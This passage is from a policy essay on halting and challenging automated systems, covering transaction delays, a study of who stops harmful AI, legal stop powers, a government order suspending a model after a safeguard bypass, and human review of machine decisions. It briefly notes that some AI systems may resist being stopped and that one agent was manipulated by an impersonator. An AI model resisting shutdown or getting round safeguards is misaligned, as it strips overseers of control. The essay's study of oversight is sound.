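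On 17 April, after the 24 hours had passed, the attacker took out a *flash loan* of about $1 billion. Such a loan needs no collateral because the whole transaction fails unless the borrower repays the loan within it. The attacker used the money to get about 80% of the votes, approved the proposal, emptied the project and repaid the loan. *SoK* (2024) puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

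The proposal was public for a day and nobody stopped it. The bigger fault was that the delay came before the vote. The proposal had little support during those 24 hours, so even someone who read it might not have worried, and once the votes arrived, there was no time left. A day's wait after the vote would have revealed that a stranger had suddenly taken control, whereas adding a second day before it would have given readers another chance to find the hidden code. Beanstalk could also have refused to count borrowed votes. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes time-weighted voting, under which tokens held for only a few seconds would count for almost nothing.

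An audit might have caught the fault, but Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor, Omniscia, said the code in use differed from the code it had examined. Beanstalk's developers disputed Omniscia's account.

Delaying rule changes can also hold up urgent repairs, as it did at Compound, a lending platform that rewarded users with its own token. At the end of September 2021, an upgrade introduced an error that let some users claim far too many tokens. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said that up to about 280,000 tokens were at risk, worth more than $80 million at the time. Nobody could switch the rewards off, and repairs had to go through the same process as any other rule change. That took about seven days, with two days' notice, three days of voting and a two-day time lock.

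While the repair was pending, someone used a function that anyone could call to move roughly 200,000 more tokens from a reserve into the faulty contract, where users could claim them. Compound's emergency guardian could pause activities such as borrowing but had no power over rewards. Some users returned what they had received, though the software did not force them to.

The faulty upgrade had gone through the same seven-day process, but no one caught the error during that time. The delay then kept everyone from fixing it.

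### Making use of the waiting time

A delay works only if someone is watching, can understand what is pending and has the power to cancel it. A person who buys a kettle online meets these conditions without trying, but most people affected by a rule change don't, so the institution has to arrange for the conditions to be met.

People can be paid to check transactions and rule changes during the delay. A rollup can give a successful challenger part of the operator's deposit, but challengers earn nothing while the operator is honest, so they may stop checking. A regular fee for reviewers is more dependable. For important changes, the delay could also continue until at least one independent reviewer had signed a report, so that a lack of objections wouldn't count as approval.

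How well people understand a rule change depends on what the institution publishes. Suppose an agency wants to change the rule its software uses to detect fraud. Few claimants could learn much from the code, but they would understand a notice that, under the new rule, the agency would have accused 9,000 people last year instead of 600. The agency could run the rule on old cases and publish the result at the start of the delay. A claimants' association would then know to investigate the increase in accusations.

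The power to cancel needs an emergency version, because some changes can't wait. Beanstalk's emergency route could do anything an ordinary vote could, including giving away all the money, so it attracted an attacker. Compound's emergency powers didn't cover the part that failed. A safer design would let a small group stop payments immediately but not send money or write new rules. The stop could end automatically after, say, ten days, which is long enough for Compound's ordinary process to approve a repair. Only a full vote could extend it. A thief who captured this power could disrupt payments but not steal the funds. Honest users would still have to wait for their money, so the group should have to publish its reasons at once.

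Payment delays also need exceptions for urgent bills and for people the customer pays regularly. The Reserve Bank of India would let payers exempt a particular transfer or recipient, but acknowledges that fraudsters may persuade victims to use the exemption. In the same paper, it proposes that a trusted person approve transfers above ₹50,000 for customers who are 70 or over or have disabilities. Customers could rejoin this arrangement at any time, but leaving it would take effect only after 24 hours. To reduce the risk of fraud, exemptions for new recipients could similarly take effect after a day and be cancelled immediately. A member of staff would still have to check urgent payments to new recipients.

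### Choosing the length of a delay

The earlier rule determines when to hold a decision, but not for how long. A longer delay stops more fraud, but each extra day usually stops less than the one before, while the harm to honest customers can grow faster as they miss deadlines. The best time to end the hold is when another day would do more harm to honest customers than it would prevent by stopping fraud.

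Suppose a bank's customers send £1 billion in a month. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026) puts scam losses after the refund rule at £116 per £1 million sent. At that rate, scam losses at this bank would be £116,000. The other figures are invented. The bank's software flags 1,000 payments, of which 50 are scams worth £58,000 in total and 950 are genuine. A one-hour delay stops 30% of the flagged fraud and costs an honest customer £1 on average; a one-day delay stops 60% and costs £10; a two-day delay stops 70% and costs £25; and a four-day delay stops 75% and costs £60.

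| Maximum delay | Fraud stopped | Cost if all honest payments wait the full time | Net benefit | Cost if staff clear 90% of them within an hour | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £17,400 | £950 | £16,450 | £950 | £16,450 |
| 1 day | £34,800 | £9,500 | £25,300 | £1,805 | £32,995 |
| 2 days | £40,600 | £23,750 | £16,850 | £3,230 | £37,370 |
| 4 days | £43,500 | £57,000 | −£13,500 | £6,555 | £36,945 |

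If every flagged payment waits the full time, a one-day hold is best and a four-day hold does more harm than good. If staff quickly clear most honest payments, a two-day hold is best, because only the difficult cases wait that long. A bank that wants a longer maximum should therefore have to show that it answers its customers quickly. The table leaves out the cost of the extra staff, who are worthwhile only if they cost less than the roughly £12,000 a month they add to the best result.

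Quick clearance could also let some scams through. If 42% of victims gave a false reason, as in the romance fraud cases, and staff believed all of them, the benefit of a two-day maximum would fall to about £20,300, but two days would still be the best choice.

The bank might prefer four days. Moving from two days to four stops another £2,900 of fraud and costs honest customers another £3,325, but the bank pays only for interest and charges. If these make up a tenth of customers' costs, the longer delay costs the bank about £330 and saves it much more in refunds to victims. The FCA's requirement to release payments promptly counters this incentive only if someone enforces it. The FCA already expects banks to record the reason for each delay, its length and whether the payment went through. Publishing those figures for each bank would show outsiders how many honest payments it held, and for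 how long.

The Indian proposal would instead delay every large transfer. Suppose 200,000 of the bank's payments exceed the threshold and account for 98.5% of scam losses. If an hour's wait stops 30% of those losses, it saves about £34,300, or 17p for each payment delayed. The delay is worthwhile only if an hour's wait costs the average customer less than that. If customers had exempted the recipients of 90% of these payments, and none of those recipients were fraudsters, the saving per delayed payment would rise to £1.71. A delay for everyone may therefore be worthwhile only with exemptions, so it is especially important that a fraudster can't talk a victim into adding one on the spot.

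## Deciding who may stop an automated system

Delays and circuit breakers deal only with problems their designers expected. When software starts accusing the wrong people of fraud, somebody has to notice and switch it off. Michigan's unemployment agency could presumably have switched off MiDAS at any time between 2013 and 2015, but the workers who knew its accusations were false had no authority to make the agency do so.

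The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that a stop button is of little use without rules about who may press it and when. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine:

- What can people interrupt, and could the stop itself cause harm?
- Who may order a stop, and who may object to it?
- What evidence is enough to justify one?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging the danger?

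An escalator is the simplest case. The button stops the whole machine at once, anyone may press it, and nobody needs expertise to see that a person is trapped. Yet in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught at the bottom of an escalator, and more than twenty minutes passed before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Easy access is also risky, because a sudden stop can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters.

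All four questions are harder in the case of the tenant whom 30 landlords' AI agents refused in one day. Each agent may combine a model run by one company with a program run by another. If the first company cuts off the model, the program can still send refusals it has already prepared. If one landlord switches off her agent, the other 29 continue, and the refusals stay in the rental site's records. No single party can stop the whole process. Each refusal looks ordinary to the landlord who issued it, and the tenant, who has the best evidence of a problem, has no authority to stop anything.

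Giving more people the authority to stop a system makes it necessary to check who they are. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. Some systems may also resist being stopped, so the controls should work without their cooperation.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents and recorded for each one what stopped the system, if anything did, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had registered in advance or by deciding the case himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

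Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private organisations halted systems in 76 cases, public agencies ordered stops in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone had a usable way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Perez divided these cases by whether the gap was mainly legal, meaning that nobody had the authority to carry out or compel a stop, or technical:

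| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **All** | **506** | **126** | **80%** |

Authority was missing, for example, in the case of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of suspending it. The pattern was different for systems that act with little supervision, such as driverless cars, where the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

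The split between law and technology depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as lacking authority, reasoning that the main need was a legal duty to remove the content. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Counting all 331 as technical instead would lower the share of cases missing authority from 80% to 28%. That is an extreme assumption, and Perez's own milder test gives 68%, but the finding is much less secure than it appears from the 80% figure.

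The figure for incidents without a stop does not depend on this rule, but it has other weaknesses. The database collects things that went wrong, so a system that someone stopped before it did harm is less likely to appear. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

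Stops are also hard to define. Perez counted Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a car killed a pedestrian, but did not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child. The study is therefore good evidence that institutions often fail to interrupt harms that reach the news, but it cannot show how often AI systems in general need stopping.

### What the law requires

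Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Three of these, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. The others apply to a service or to someone's use of it.

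The AI Act divides the power to stop a system among several parties. A company that supplies a high-risk system must build in a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The organisation that uses the system must suspend it if it has reason to think that normal use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but they cannot stop the system themselves. The AI omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the stop-button requirement and the duty to suspend will not apply before December 2027.

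Even then, an agency that saves money by automating its decisions will have to judge for itself when to stop the system and lose those savings. Vietnam's law relies less on the operator's judgment, because state agencies can order a suspension after a serious incident. One of the Korean laws lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body. That power would not cover a system that wrongly penalized many people for fraud.

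### How affected people could trigger a stop

Under the AI Act, people can complain to a national authority if they think someone has broken the rules. A complaint costs little and needs no lawyer. But the authority only has to take it into account, and has no deadline for deciding whether the system is dangerous. If the authority decides that it is, the operator has at most 15 working days to correct the problem. The GDPR is stronger in some respects. A data protection authority can temporarily ban the use of personal data, and people can go to court if they hear nothing about their complaint for three months, though that would have been too late for the tenant who lost her flat on day 40.

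Perez proposes that when an organisation using an AI system submits credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate that evidence and give a reasoned decision by a fixed date. A claimants' association would also benefit from this right, as it may notice a pattern before the agency does.

A court can act faster by issuing an *interim injunction*, an order that applies until the court has heard the full case. In urgent cases a judge may grant one the same day. American courts generally require claimants to show that they will probably win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the order is fair to the other side and in the public interest. A family about to lose its home has a much better chance of meeting this test than someone facing a penalty the state could refund.

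A claimant can sometimes get a court order without knowing who is responsible. In 2011 an English court ordered unidentified people to stop distributing intimate photographs from a woman's missing phone. But she still had to find out about the harm and go to court, and an order for one claimant may leave the system running for everyone else. A claimant also needs a legal case, which the tenant with 30 refusals might not have.

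A third possibility is a right to have a system paused after a set number of challenges. None of the seven binding laws contains such a right. The nearest example is California's PAUSE Act, a bill on companion chatbots that did not pass. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the bill would have required the operator to silence the chatbot until a person had reviewed the conversation.

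A benefits agency would need to choose carefully how many objections should pause its system. Suppose its software issues 10,000 fraud penalties a month and 2% are wrong. If 10% of the people wrongly penalised object, along with 1% of the rest, the agency receives 118 objections a month. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 20%, objections rise to 280. A threshold of 200 would pause the system after the faulty update but not before it. However, 82 organised false objections, added to the usual 118, would also pause the system when it was working normally.

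A quick check would make it much harder for a campaign to force a pause. Once there were 200 objections, an independent reviewer would have three days to examine a random 20. On these figures, about 14 of the 20 would be justified if the software were faulty, and about two if the objections came from a campaign. The pause could begin if the reviewer found eight or more justified, or missed the deadline. The second condition would prevent the agency from avoiding a pause by leaving the reviewer short of staff. The 200-objection threshold should also be expressed as a share of decisions, here 2%, because a small agency might never receive 200 objections.

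Even if people objected as soon as the agency penalised them, the faulty software would take about three weeks to reach the threshold and would have wrongly penalised some 1,400 people by then. Late letters and long forms would add to that number, so the agency should count a short objection before the person has prepared a full case. Pausing the software protects the people it would have accused next, but those already accused still need their penalties put on hold.

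| Route | Speed | Evidence needed | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a regulator | Often months; no fixed date for a decision under the AI Act | Little to complain; the regulator must find a breach or danger | Low, because the regulator decides |
| Interim court order | From the same day to several weeks | A strong case and likely irreparable harm | Moderate; wealthy rivals can use it |
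| Set number of challenges | Three days after the threshold, in this design | Enough objections and a sample that supports them | High without checks on identity and merit |

Counting objections works best when a single operator makes many similar decisions. Someone facing a rare but severe harm would do better to go to court, since she may be the only person objecting.

### When a stop does harm

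In 2013, firefighters fighting a fire on a parked oil train in Quebec shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and 47 people died. Switching off a benefits agency's software could also do serious harm if it also pays claimants' rent. A pause should therefore stop new penalties and deductions while existing payments continue.

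Stops can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government issued another with the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The disaster itself may have caused some of that damage.

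People who can stop a system may do so maliciously. One English train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each. British railways fine people for this. Courts handling interim injunctions usually make claimants promise or deposit money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong, but can reduce or waive this requirement for someone who cannot afford it. An agency could similarly penalise people who knowingly submit false objections, but it should not penalise honest mistakes, because people with good cases would then be afraid to object.

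### The operator's right to contest a stop

An operator also needs a way to challenge a stop, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. The AI company Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reported that sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors.

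The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the software flaws found in the demonstration it reviewed were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), it obeyed the order but called it disproportionate. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

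Outsiders cannot tell whether the stop was justified. The government has not published its order, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger. The later repair suggests the bypass was real, but not that it was serious enough to justify cutting off every customer. Perez points out that the government used export controls because no American law on AI gives it the power to halt a running system. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

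The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would provide part of such a process. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a large developer to limit or shut down a system after certain incidents. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, would receive a decision within five days, and could then go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force throughout. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had an answer by about 19 June, twelve days before Fable 5 fully returned. But the bill applies only after an incident, so a demonstrated bypass might not trigger it.

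When the danger is serious, it is reasonable to keep a stop order in force while the operator challenges it, because an operator could otherwise keep a harmful system running just by objecting. In return, the authority should give its reasons at once and stop no more than it needs to. Customers also need a say, because a hospital that relies on the system, for example, might know of a danger in stopping it that neither the government nor the developer had considered.

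### Conditions for restarting

The Kill Switch bill sets no time limit on a stop and no conditions for ending it. Perez found that no instrument in force specifies who may allow a system to resume, or on what evidence. He proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary, and that they state the conditions for restarting.

The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after a second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. The order had no end date. The regulator lifted it in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again.

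Each approach suits a different stage. At first, the authority may be acting on weak evidence, so it should have to justify every extension. Once it has heard the operator and established a fault, the operator should have to prove that it has fixed the fault. If the order still expired automatically at that stage, a dangerous system could restart because an official had missed a deadline.

The benefits agency should need more than a successful software update to prove that its system is fixed. An independent reviewer could run the corrected software on old cases, including those where people had successfully challenged a penalty, and contact a sample of the people it would still accuse. The claimants whose objections led to the pause should see the results and have a week to point out mistakes. The agency could then restart with 5% of its cases, with a person checking each penalty before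 it took effect, and pause again if more than 2% of those penalties were wrong.

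## Reviewing challenges properly and in sufficient numbers

Even after an agency pauses faulty software, the people already accused need a reviewer who can find and correct the mistake before the damage becomes permanent. Reviewers fail at this in two common ways. Some approve whatever the machine decided, and others work carefully but receive more challenges than they can read.

### What a reviewer needs

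In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out the requests and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report. If the report is right, a patient who asked could truthfully have been told that a doctor had refused the claim, even though no doctor had opened the file.

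A real review therefore needs a minimum amount of time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Time pressure made the examiners more lenient, but it may make appeals reviewers stricter if upholding the machine's decision takes one click and overturning it takes a page of reasons.

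The reviewer also needs evidence the machine did not have. In Martin's case in Michigan, that would have meant calling her or her employer to learn about her fortnightly paycheck. The reviewer should also be independent. The Court in *Goldberg* barred anyone who had taken part in the original decision from reviewing it. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the software it reviews has much the same defect, as does an employee whose bonus depends on how few penalties she cancels.

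Finally, the reviewer must have the power to change both the outcome and whatever would cause it to recur. If an officer cancels Martin's penalty but can't correct how the system records her income, her next paycheck will trigger another.

An institution can test its reviewers by slipping in cases whose right answer it already knows, as Naito suggests. Suppose it adds 50 wrongful penalties to the month's files, each with enough evidence to show the error. The appeal process is working if reviewers cancel 45 of them, but not if they cancel only 10.

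### How well people check machines

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies assume. They often miss an algorithm's mistakes, and when they override it they frequently make the result worse. He argues that such policies can also do harm, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who supposedly checks it. He proposes requiring agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that their form of oversight works in practice, and then to submit that evidence for public review.

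Later experiments mostly support his doubts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, each with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%, so expertise gave them only limited protection. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who received sound advice.

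People may defer to any confident adviser, whether human or algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed advice from an algorithm no more closely than the same advice from a human expert. A check by a second official could therefore fail because that official defers to the colleague's recommendation.

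Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In most of these studies, the person had the same information as the machine, or less. In an appeal, somebody has objected, which is a reason for doubt, and may have sent new evidence, such as a payslip that the software didn't have. Green's critique is therefore a stronger argument against having an official approve every automated decision than against having a reviewer hear challenges. But the reviewer will be similarly inclined to agree with the software if the first thing on her screen is "fraud, 97% confidence".

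Changing when a reviewer sees the machine's answer may help. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied how long an algorithm took to respond while people made simple visual judgments. When the algorithm responded more slowly, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, they described using the wait to think about how they and the algorithm had each reached an estimate. The study is a reason to try a delay, but it doesn't show how much a delay would help reviewers, because judging a picture is far easier than judging a disputed fraud penalty. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested related measures, such as making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less.

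An appeals office could have the reviewer read the claimant's evidence and write a provisional answer before opening the machine's conclusion. If the two differed, she would have to explain which was right and why. This might add only five minutes to a case, but that matters over hundreds of cases.

### Whether the reviewer must be a person

The rights described earlier often promise human intervention, and some scholars think this is the wrong promise. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: that people decide more accurately, that human decision-makers let the affected person take part and hear reasons, that machines decide without proper reasoning or attention to the individual, and that machine decisions have bad effects on others. He concludes that none supports a general right. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to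 a "well-calibrated machine decision".

The demand for human decisions is easiest to criticize on accuracy. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was good at locating defective water pipes, after residents pressed for human decisions. The people who took over found defective pipes at a much lower rate. Huq also points out that people always play some part in an automated decision, since they choose its data and its goal. In his view, a demand for a human decision is a demand about when people get involved.

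That last point can be turned against him, because someone who designs a system in January can't hear what a claimant has to say in June. Huq recounts how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. She got the mistake corrected when one conscientious official looked into it. Calibration alone would not have protected her. A system is calibrated if, among people it rates 90% likely to be ineligible, about 90% really are. Out of 1,000 such people, about 100 are eligible, and the system can refuse them all and still be perfectly calibrated. They need someone or something to consider new evidence about their individual cases. This is an argument for a hearing, but it supports a human hearing only if machines are worse at giving one.

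Lobel (2024) goes further than Huq, arguing in *Automation Rights* that where AI outperforms people, the law should sometimes require its use and sometimes prohibit human intervention. She objects that lawmakers count the failures of machines without asking how often people fail at the same task. She would compare the two on present performance, access, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability. Aviation already has a rule of the kind she wants, which allows aircraft to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

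Some evidence supports Lobel's view. The results collected by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that letting people override an AI system will often do harm if the system is better than they are and they have no information it lacks. Lobel also gives examples where automation removes the need for a challenge, such as clearing old criminal records automatically so that nobody has to apply. Likewise, an agency that discovers an error in its software should correct every affected file without waiting for appeals.

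Autopilots, however, get constant feedback about a fact nobody disputes, the aircraft's height. An appeal about a fraud penalty may depend on whether a claimant is telling the truth, and the agency may never find out. People and machines also make mistakes differently. Suppose 10,000 people deserve to win their challenges, and an AI reviewer wrongly rejects 4% of them while human reviewers wrongly reject 8%. After one review the AI is better, with 400 mistakes against 800. Suppose everyone who lost then tries again.

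| First review | Second review | People still wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The same AI | 400 |
| Person | A different person | 64 |
| AI | Person | 32 |

An AI that reviews the same file twice will repeat its mistakes. The calculation assumes that a second reviewer's errors are unrelated to the first's, which is too optimistic because a confusing case is confusing for every reviewer. It also assumes that everyone who loses tries again. But the ranking would probably hold under weaker assumptions, and it is a better reason to keep people in the process than any claim that they are more accurate. Lobel's comparison should cover the whole sequence of reviews, and a ban on human intervention would rule out the sequence that performs best in this calculation.

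### Review in tiers

Tomašev and colleagues propose three tiers of oversight for markets of AI agents. In the lowest tier, AI overseers watch transactions as they happen, enforce simple rules and flag signs of fraud or manipulation. Automated adjudicators in the second tier take the flagged cases and can temporarily freeze an account or transaction while they gather data. Human experts in the third tier review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. The system depends on a record of the agents' actions that investigators can follow and nobody can alter.

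The design suits decisions made in seconds, because a machine can impose a hold immediately and a person can decide later. Its weak point is the step from the second tier to the third. The adjudicator decides which cases are complex, and many wrongful decisions look simple. Martin's mismatch came from subtracting one number from another, so nothing about it would have led a sorting system to send it to an expert. The 30 refusals the tenant received from landlords' agents would have been recorded as 30 routine cases.

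People should therefore be able to send their own case up to a human reviewer, however the software rates it. A random sample of the cases that are not sent up should also go to the experts, so that they learn what they are missing. The middle tier could grant a challenge by itself when the evidence is clear, such as a payslip that matches the employer's record, but could not finally refuse one. Granting too many challenges costs the agency some money, which it could estimate from a sample of the grants, while refusing too many harms people who may have no further recourse.

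British complaint bodies are cautiously adopting AI. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Introducing the new virtual assistant* promises that AI will support administrative tasks and that a person will make every decision. The Legal Ombudsman's *An update on LeO's digital transformation strategy* (2026) reports that the body, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, has automated part of its sorting and begun using an AI-supported tool for writing decisions. A person using such a tool still formally makes the decision, but whether she does so in practice depends on whether she reaches her conclusion before or after reading the draft.

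### Why a high reversal rate can mislead

Appeals offices often publish how many decisions they overturn, but readers can learn little from that figure alone. American health insurance is an example. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the public health cover that most older Americans are entitled to, and they require approval before many treatments. Insurers made nearly 53 million of these approval decisions in 2024, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation, and refused about 4.1 million requests wholly or partly. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, and at least partly succeeded in about 81% of those appeals.

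The appeal figures are consistent with two explanations. Insurers may be improperly refusing care on a huge scale and relying on patients to give up, or doctors may be appealing only when they have a strong case, with most of the other refusals being correct. If every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, insurers made about 380,000 mistakes. If those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total is about 3.3 million. Even the lower estimate may be too high, because some appeals succeed after a doctor sends a document missing from the first request, so the original refusal may have been reasonable. The figures also don't distinguish refusals influenced by software from those people made unaided.

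The solution is to check cases that nobody appealed. Inspectors from the US health department did something similar for a 2022 report, using a random sample of about 250 refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Their medical reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests should have been approved under Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, about 530,000 of the refusals in 2024 would have been wrong. The sample is old and insurers' practices have changed, but it shows that the higher estimate is probably far too high and that the number of mistakes is still very large.

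Such a check isn't expensive. If the true error rate is around 13%, a random sample of 500 files will usually estimate it to within three percentage points. An agency that publishes its reversal rate should publish this estimate beside it, along with the share of people who appealed.

Low appeal rates also weaken tiered review. In the earlier example, the AI reviewer wrongly rejected 400 people. If only 11.5% of them asked for a human review, the human reviewer would see 46 cases and correct about 42, leaving about 358 people wrongly rejected. An institution that relies on people to request the second review has to make requesting it very easy.

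### AI-written complaints in Britain

Making decisions easy to challenge creates the opposite problem. A person can now produce a long formal complaint in minutes. British institutions have spent much of 2026 describing the result, but they have counted only part of what they describe.

The Legal Ombudsman's *2025/26 annual complaints data and insight* records 14,259 new complaints, 37% more than the year before, but doesn't show who or what wrote them. Conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling property, made up 73% of the rise in complaints that the Ombudsman accepted. AI tools can help a client complain about a divorce lawyer just as well as about a conveyancer, so such a concentrated rise suggests that something went wrong in conveyancing. The growth also began before the chatbots, with Today's Family Lawyer reporting 6,349 complaints for 2019/20 and 10,447 for 2024/25. Legal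 Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* adds that the regulators of solicitors and barristers had also seen sharp rises, and that none of the three bodies could explain them. In Mondaq's *AI Led Complaints in the Disciplinary Context*, a law firm that defends such complaints gives its informed opinion that AI is almost certainly part of the reason.

The Ombudsman then commissioned research on AI itself. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports an Ipsos survey of 2,196 adults, 22% of whom had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year. Of these, 54% had used an AI tool to help. Among those who used AI to decide whether to complain, 47% said it had influenced them not to and 32% said it had influenced them to go ahead. Chatbots may therefore have prevented more complaints than they caused. However, the last two percentages are based on only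 some of the roughly 260 people who had used AI, and on their own accounts of what swayed them. The Ombudsman also had no way to know whether the advice was good, so some of the people who dropped their complaints may have had strong ones.

The Ombudsman's staff also found signs of AI use in 51% of the complaint files they examined. The signs included heavy formatting, legal references that nobody could substantiate, and no clear request. A person might write a rambling complaint with all three signs without using AI, and a user might correct a chatbot's concise draft so that it has none. The Ombudsman found a possible link between heavy AI use and complaints that are harder to resolve, but this is hard to interpret because some of the signs used to detect AI themselves make a complaint hard to resolve.

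Other evidence is mostly second-hand or about the length of complaints. Media Drum World, summarising a Guardian report, gives government figures for employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers. Individuals brought 14,000 new claims between April and June, 28% more than a year earlier, and 70,000 cases were still open at the end of June. Layoffs or changes in employment law could also raise the number of new claims. The tribunals concluded fewer cases in the same months, which adds to the backlog regardless of how many claims arrive. There is no count of complaints to councils, but Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, told the Guardian that complaints once ran to about two pages and that most are now around ten times as long.

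The rise in complaints is broadest at the financial ombudsman. LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reports that the service expects 228,600 new complaints this year, 15% more than it budgeted for, with the increase spread across types of product. A general cause such as AI would produce a rise across products, but so would the cost of living, which the service also names. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that up to a third of a sample of the service's recent cases seemed to be written with heavy help from AI. Some people replied to a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. The service nevertheless called this "not yet a major operational issue".

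| Institution | Counted | Estimated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Ombudsman | 37% more complaints in a year | AI signs in 51% of sampled files; effect on volume unknown |
| Employment tribunals | 28% more individual claims in a year | AI's share of the rise |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Demand 15% above budget | AI help in up to a third of a sample |
| Transport for London | Record 4,769 information requests, 5% above the old peak | More appeals that look AI-written |
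| Councils | No national count | Complaints ten times as long |

Institutions have good evidence that they are receiving more complaints, but much weaker evidence about how much of the increase is due to AI. They know least about whether AI-assisted complaints deserve to succeed, which, as *Generative complaints* points out, the raw numbers don't show. A benefits agency can still plan its appeals office, because for that it needs to know how many challenges arrive and how long each one takes, and it can record both without guessing whether AI helped write them.

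### How many reviewers it takes

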